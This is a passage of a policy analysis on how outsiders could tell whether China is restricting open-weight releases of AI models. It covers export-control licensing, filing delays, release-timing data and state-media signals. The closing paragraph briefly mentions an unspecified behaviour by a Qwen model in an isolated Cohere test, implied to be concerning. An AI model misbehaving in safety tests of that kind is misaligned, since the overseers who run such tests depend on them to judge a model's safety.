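The final Catalogue will be public. In it, the ministries could move large models from the restricted class to the prohibited one, which would end open releases above the thresholds. The commerce ministry could also put models on the dual-use list, with much the same effect. A Catalogue that did not mention automatic licences would be harder to interpret, because the ministry could still introduce them in a separate notice. If licensing began before any notice had mentioned open releases, developers could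 reasonably conclude that the promise had lapsed.

The final rules might also name a testing body. Kendra Schaefer argued on the Trivium China podcast in July that the commerce ministry knows nothing about AI safety and would have to base its approvals on a security test run by someone else. If the ministry appointed an organisation to run that test, it would probably intend to examine models before release rather than just record them, though most might still pass.

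The government's description of the revision is less informative, because officials would probably describe a much stricter Catalogue the same way. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the government presents the draft as part of the ministry's routine management of technology trade, aimed at no particular country.

New rules for Chinese model-sharing sites would be nearly as clear a signal as the Catalogue. ModelScope might limit downloads of large models to users in China, or developers might stop posting weights on Hugging Face. Cheung and Wang think Beijing's tiered approach would confine the most sensitive models to domestic use. A company would rarely choose on its own to release a model only in China, since it would be giving the model to Chinese competitors while losing foreign users.

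US sanctions could also lead Hugging Face, an American site, to remove Chinese models. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that train their models on the answers of American ones. If a sanctioned company's models disappeared from Hugging Face, outsiders would need to check whether foreigners could still download them from ModelScope, a Chinese site, to help tell whether China had restricted them.

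### Slow paperwork

A registration or licence application that stays pending could stop a release as effectively as a refusal, but would be weaker evidence of intent to restrict. Schaefer says the ministry's licences for rare earths ran late even when Chinese leaders, the ministry, the buyer and the seller all wanted the sale to go through. Companies that wanted to send data abroad had similar trouble with the Cyberspace Administration for two and a half years. Its officials had to approve only safe data, but nobody had told them what counted as safe, so they stopped approving anything. Schaefer expects the same problem with AI models.

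Filing times for the draft's other technologies could help show whether officials are deliberately delaying open releases of strong models. The same ministry handles filings for the solar and biomedical technologies among the 40. If those also took months, the ministry would probably be overloaded, but if they took a week while the models waited, officials would more likely be holding the models back. Outsiders could make this comparison only if enough companies disclosed their filings.

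### The wait between launch and weights

The gap that Schaefer predicted between online access and the release of weights is one of the few signals that anyone can measure:

| Model | Launch | Weights | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 23 October | 4 November | About 12 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Not by 5 December | 19 days so far |
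| GLM-5.4 | About 23 November | Not by 5 December | About 12 days so far |

Moonshot uploaded K3 a day ahead of schedule, so official paperwork evidently did not delay it. It published K3.1 Pro about as quickly, even though the registration requirement was in force by then. GLM-5.3 took slightly longer, and the public explanation was Z.ai's work on safeguards.

By 5 December, only Qwen4-Max had gone without open weights for longer than the earlier delays, and Alibaba had promised smaller versions, not the Max weights. GLM-5.4's delay was still shorter than GLM-5.3's. If Z.ai still hasn't released the GLM-5.4 weights in January, safety work like that on GLM-5.3 will seem a less likely reason, but the company could still be keeping the model closed to sell subscriptions.

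Once the Catalogue takes effect, how long companies wait to publish weights could be more revealing than whether they wait at all. Companies that delay for commercial reasons have no reason to wait the same amount of time. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all began to publish weights about nine weeks after launch, the ordinary licence review would be the obvious explanation.

Officials may have reviewed a model even if its weights are released soon after it is announced. A developer can apply for approval while it is still testing the model and announce the model only after officials have approved it. The weights would then appear on launch day, and outsiders would not see the delay.

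### Several companies at once

If several rivals close their best models within a few weeks, the closures look coordinated. Using the earlier figures, Alibaba and Z.ai would both close their flagships 81% of the time if both were under pressure (0.9 × 0.9), against 21% without pressure (0.7 × 0.3). The two November launches would together raise the probability of pressure from 20% to about 49%.

That calculation wrongly treats the two companies' commercial decisions as independent. Both are short of chips, and each can see what the other charges. A similar episode in the spring shows that the pattern can be misleading. According to *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026), a short article on an AI news site, developers were holding back six models in early April, including GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and one from MiniMax. Each developer said in very similar terms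 that its model needed more work and would be open eventually. The article offered regulatory pressure as one of three explanations. Yet Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and Alibaba released the weights of its largest model in August.

Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro also counts against a general restriction. If Moonshot had a 90% chance of publishing the weights without pressure and a 10% chance under it, the release lowers the probability that officials pressed all three companies from 49%, based on the two closed launches, to about 10%. Officials could still have pressed only Alibaba and Z.ai, which both attended the summer meetings, or started after Moonshot uploaded the weights on 4 November. More closed launches would be stronger evidence if they came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which have less to gain from closing their models than Alibaba.

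### Speeches and state-linked commentary

Analysts disagree about how to read Chinese leaders' speeches. Schaefer says that principles often appear in order of priority, and so gives weight to Xi's putting openness before control in July. On this view, a later speech that put control first would be a warning. If Webster is right that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two, the order is a much weaker signal.

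State-linked commentary was a better guide in 2026. Cheung and Wang report that by 27 July the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian was explaining to ordinary readers why different AI models might need different levels of control. The ministry proposed such a system on 16 October. Newspapers had already reported the talks by then, but the commentary gave a better idea of the form the rules would take. In October the same account told companies that they could carry on as usual, so a change in its tone could be a sign that restrictions are coming.

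The word to watch for is probably "outflow". Schaefer worries that Beijing could become so preoccupied with technology flowing abroad that it acts against its own commercial interest. Beijing has done something similar before, holding back purchases of Nvidia chips in the name of self-sufficiency while Chinese AI companies were pleading for them. When the draft came out, analysts quoted by Global Times said the Catalogue had to be updated to prevent the outflow of core technologies. State media describing open releases themselves as an outflow would be a more serious sign.

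### An attack traced to a Chinese model

A serious incident would make restrictions more likely, though it would not show that any had begun. Webster cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who suggests that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases, even if it allowed others. Schaefer calls Chinese regulators some of the most risk-averse people on the planet and thinks they might react by locking everything down.

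A company whose model was used in an attack might pause its open releases voluntarily, because customers and foreign governments would blame it first. If rivals whose models were not involved also stopped publishing in the same week, a government order would be the better explanation.

The Qwen model's behaviour in Cohere's isolated test falls well short of this. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro only weeks after Cohere reported that behaviour.
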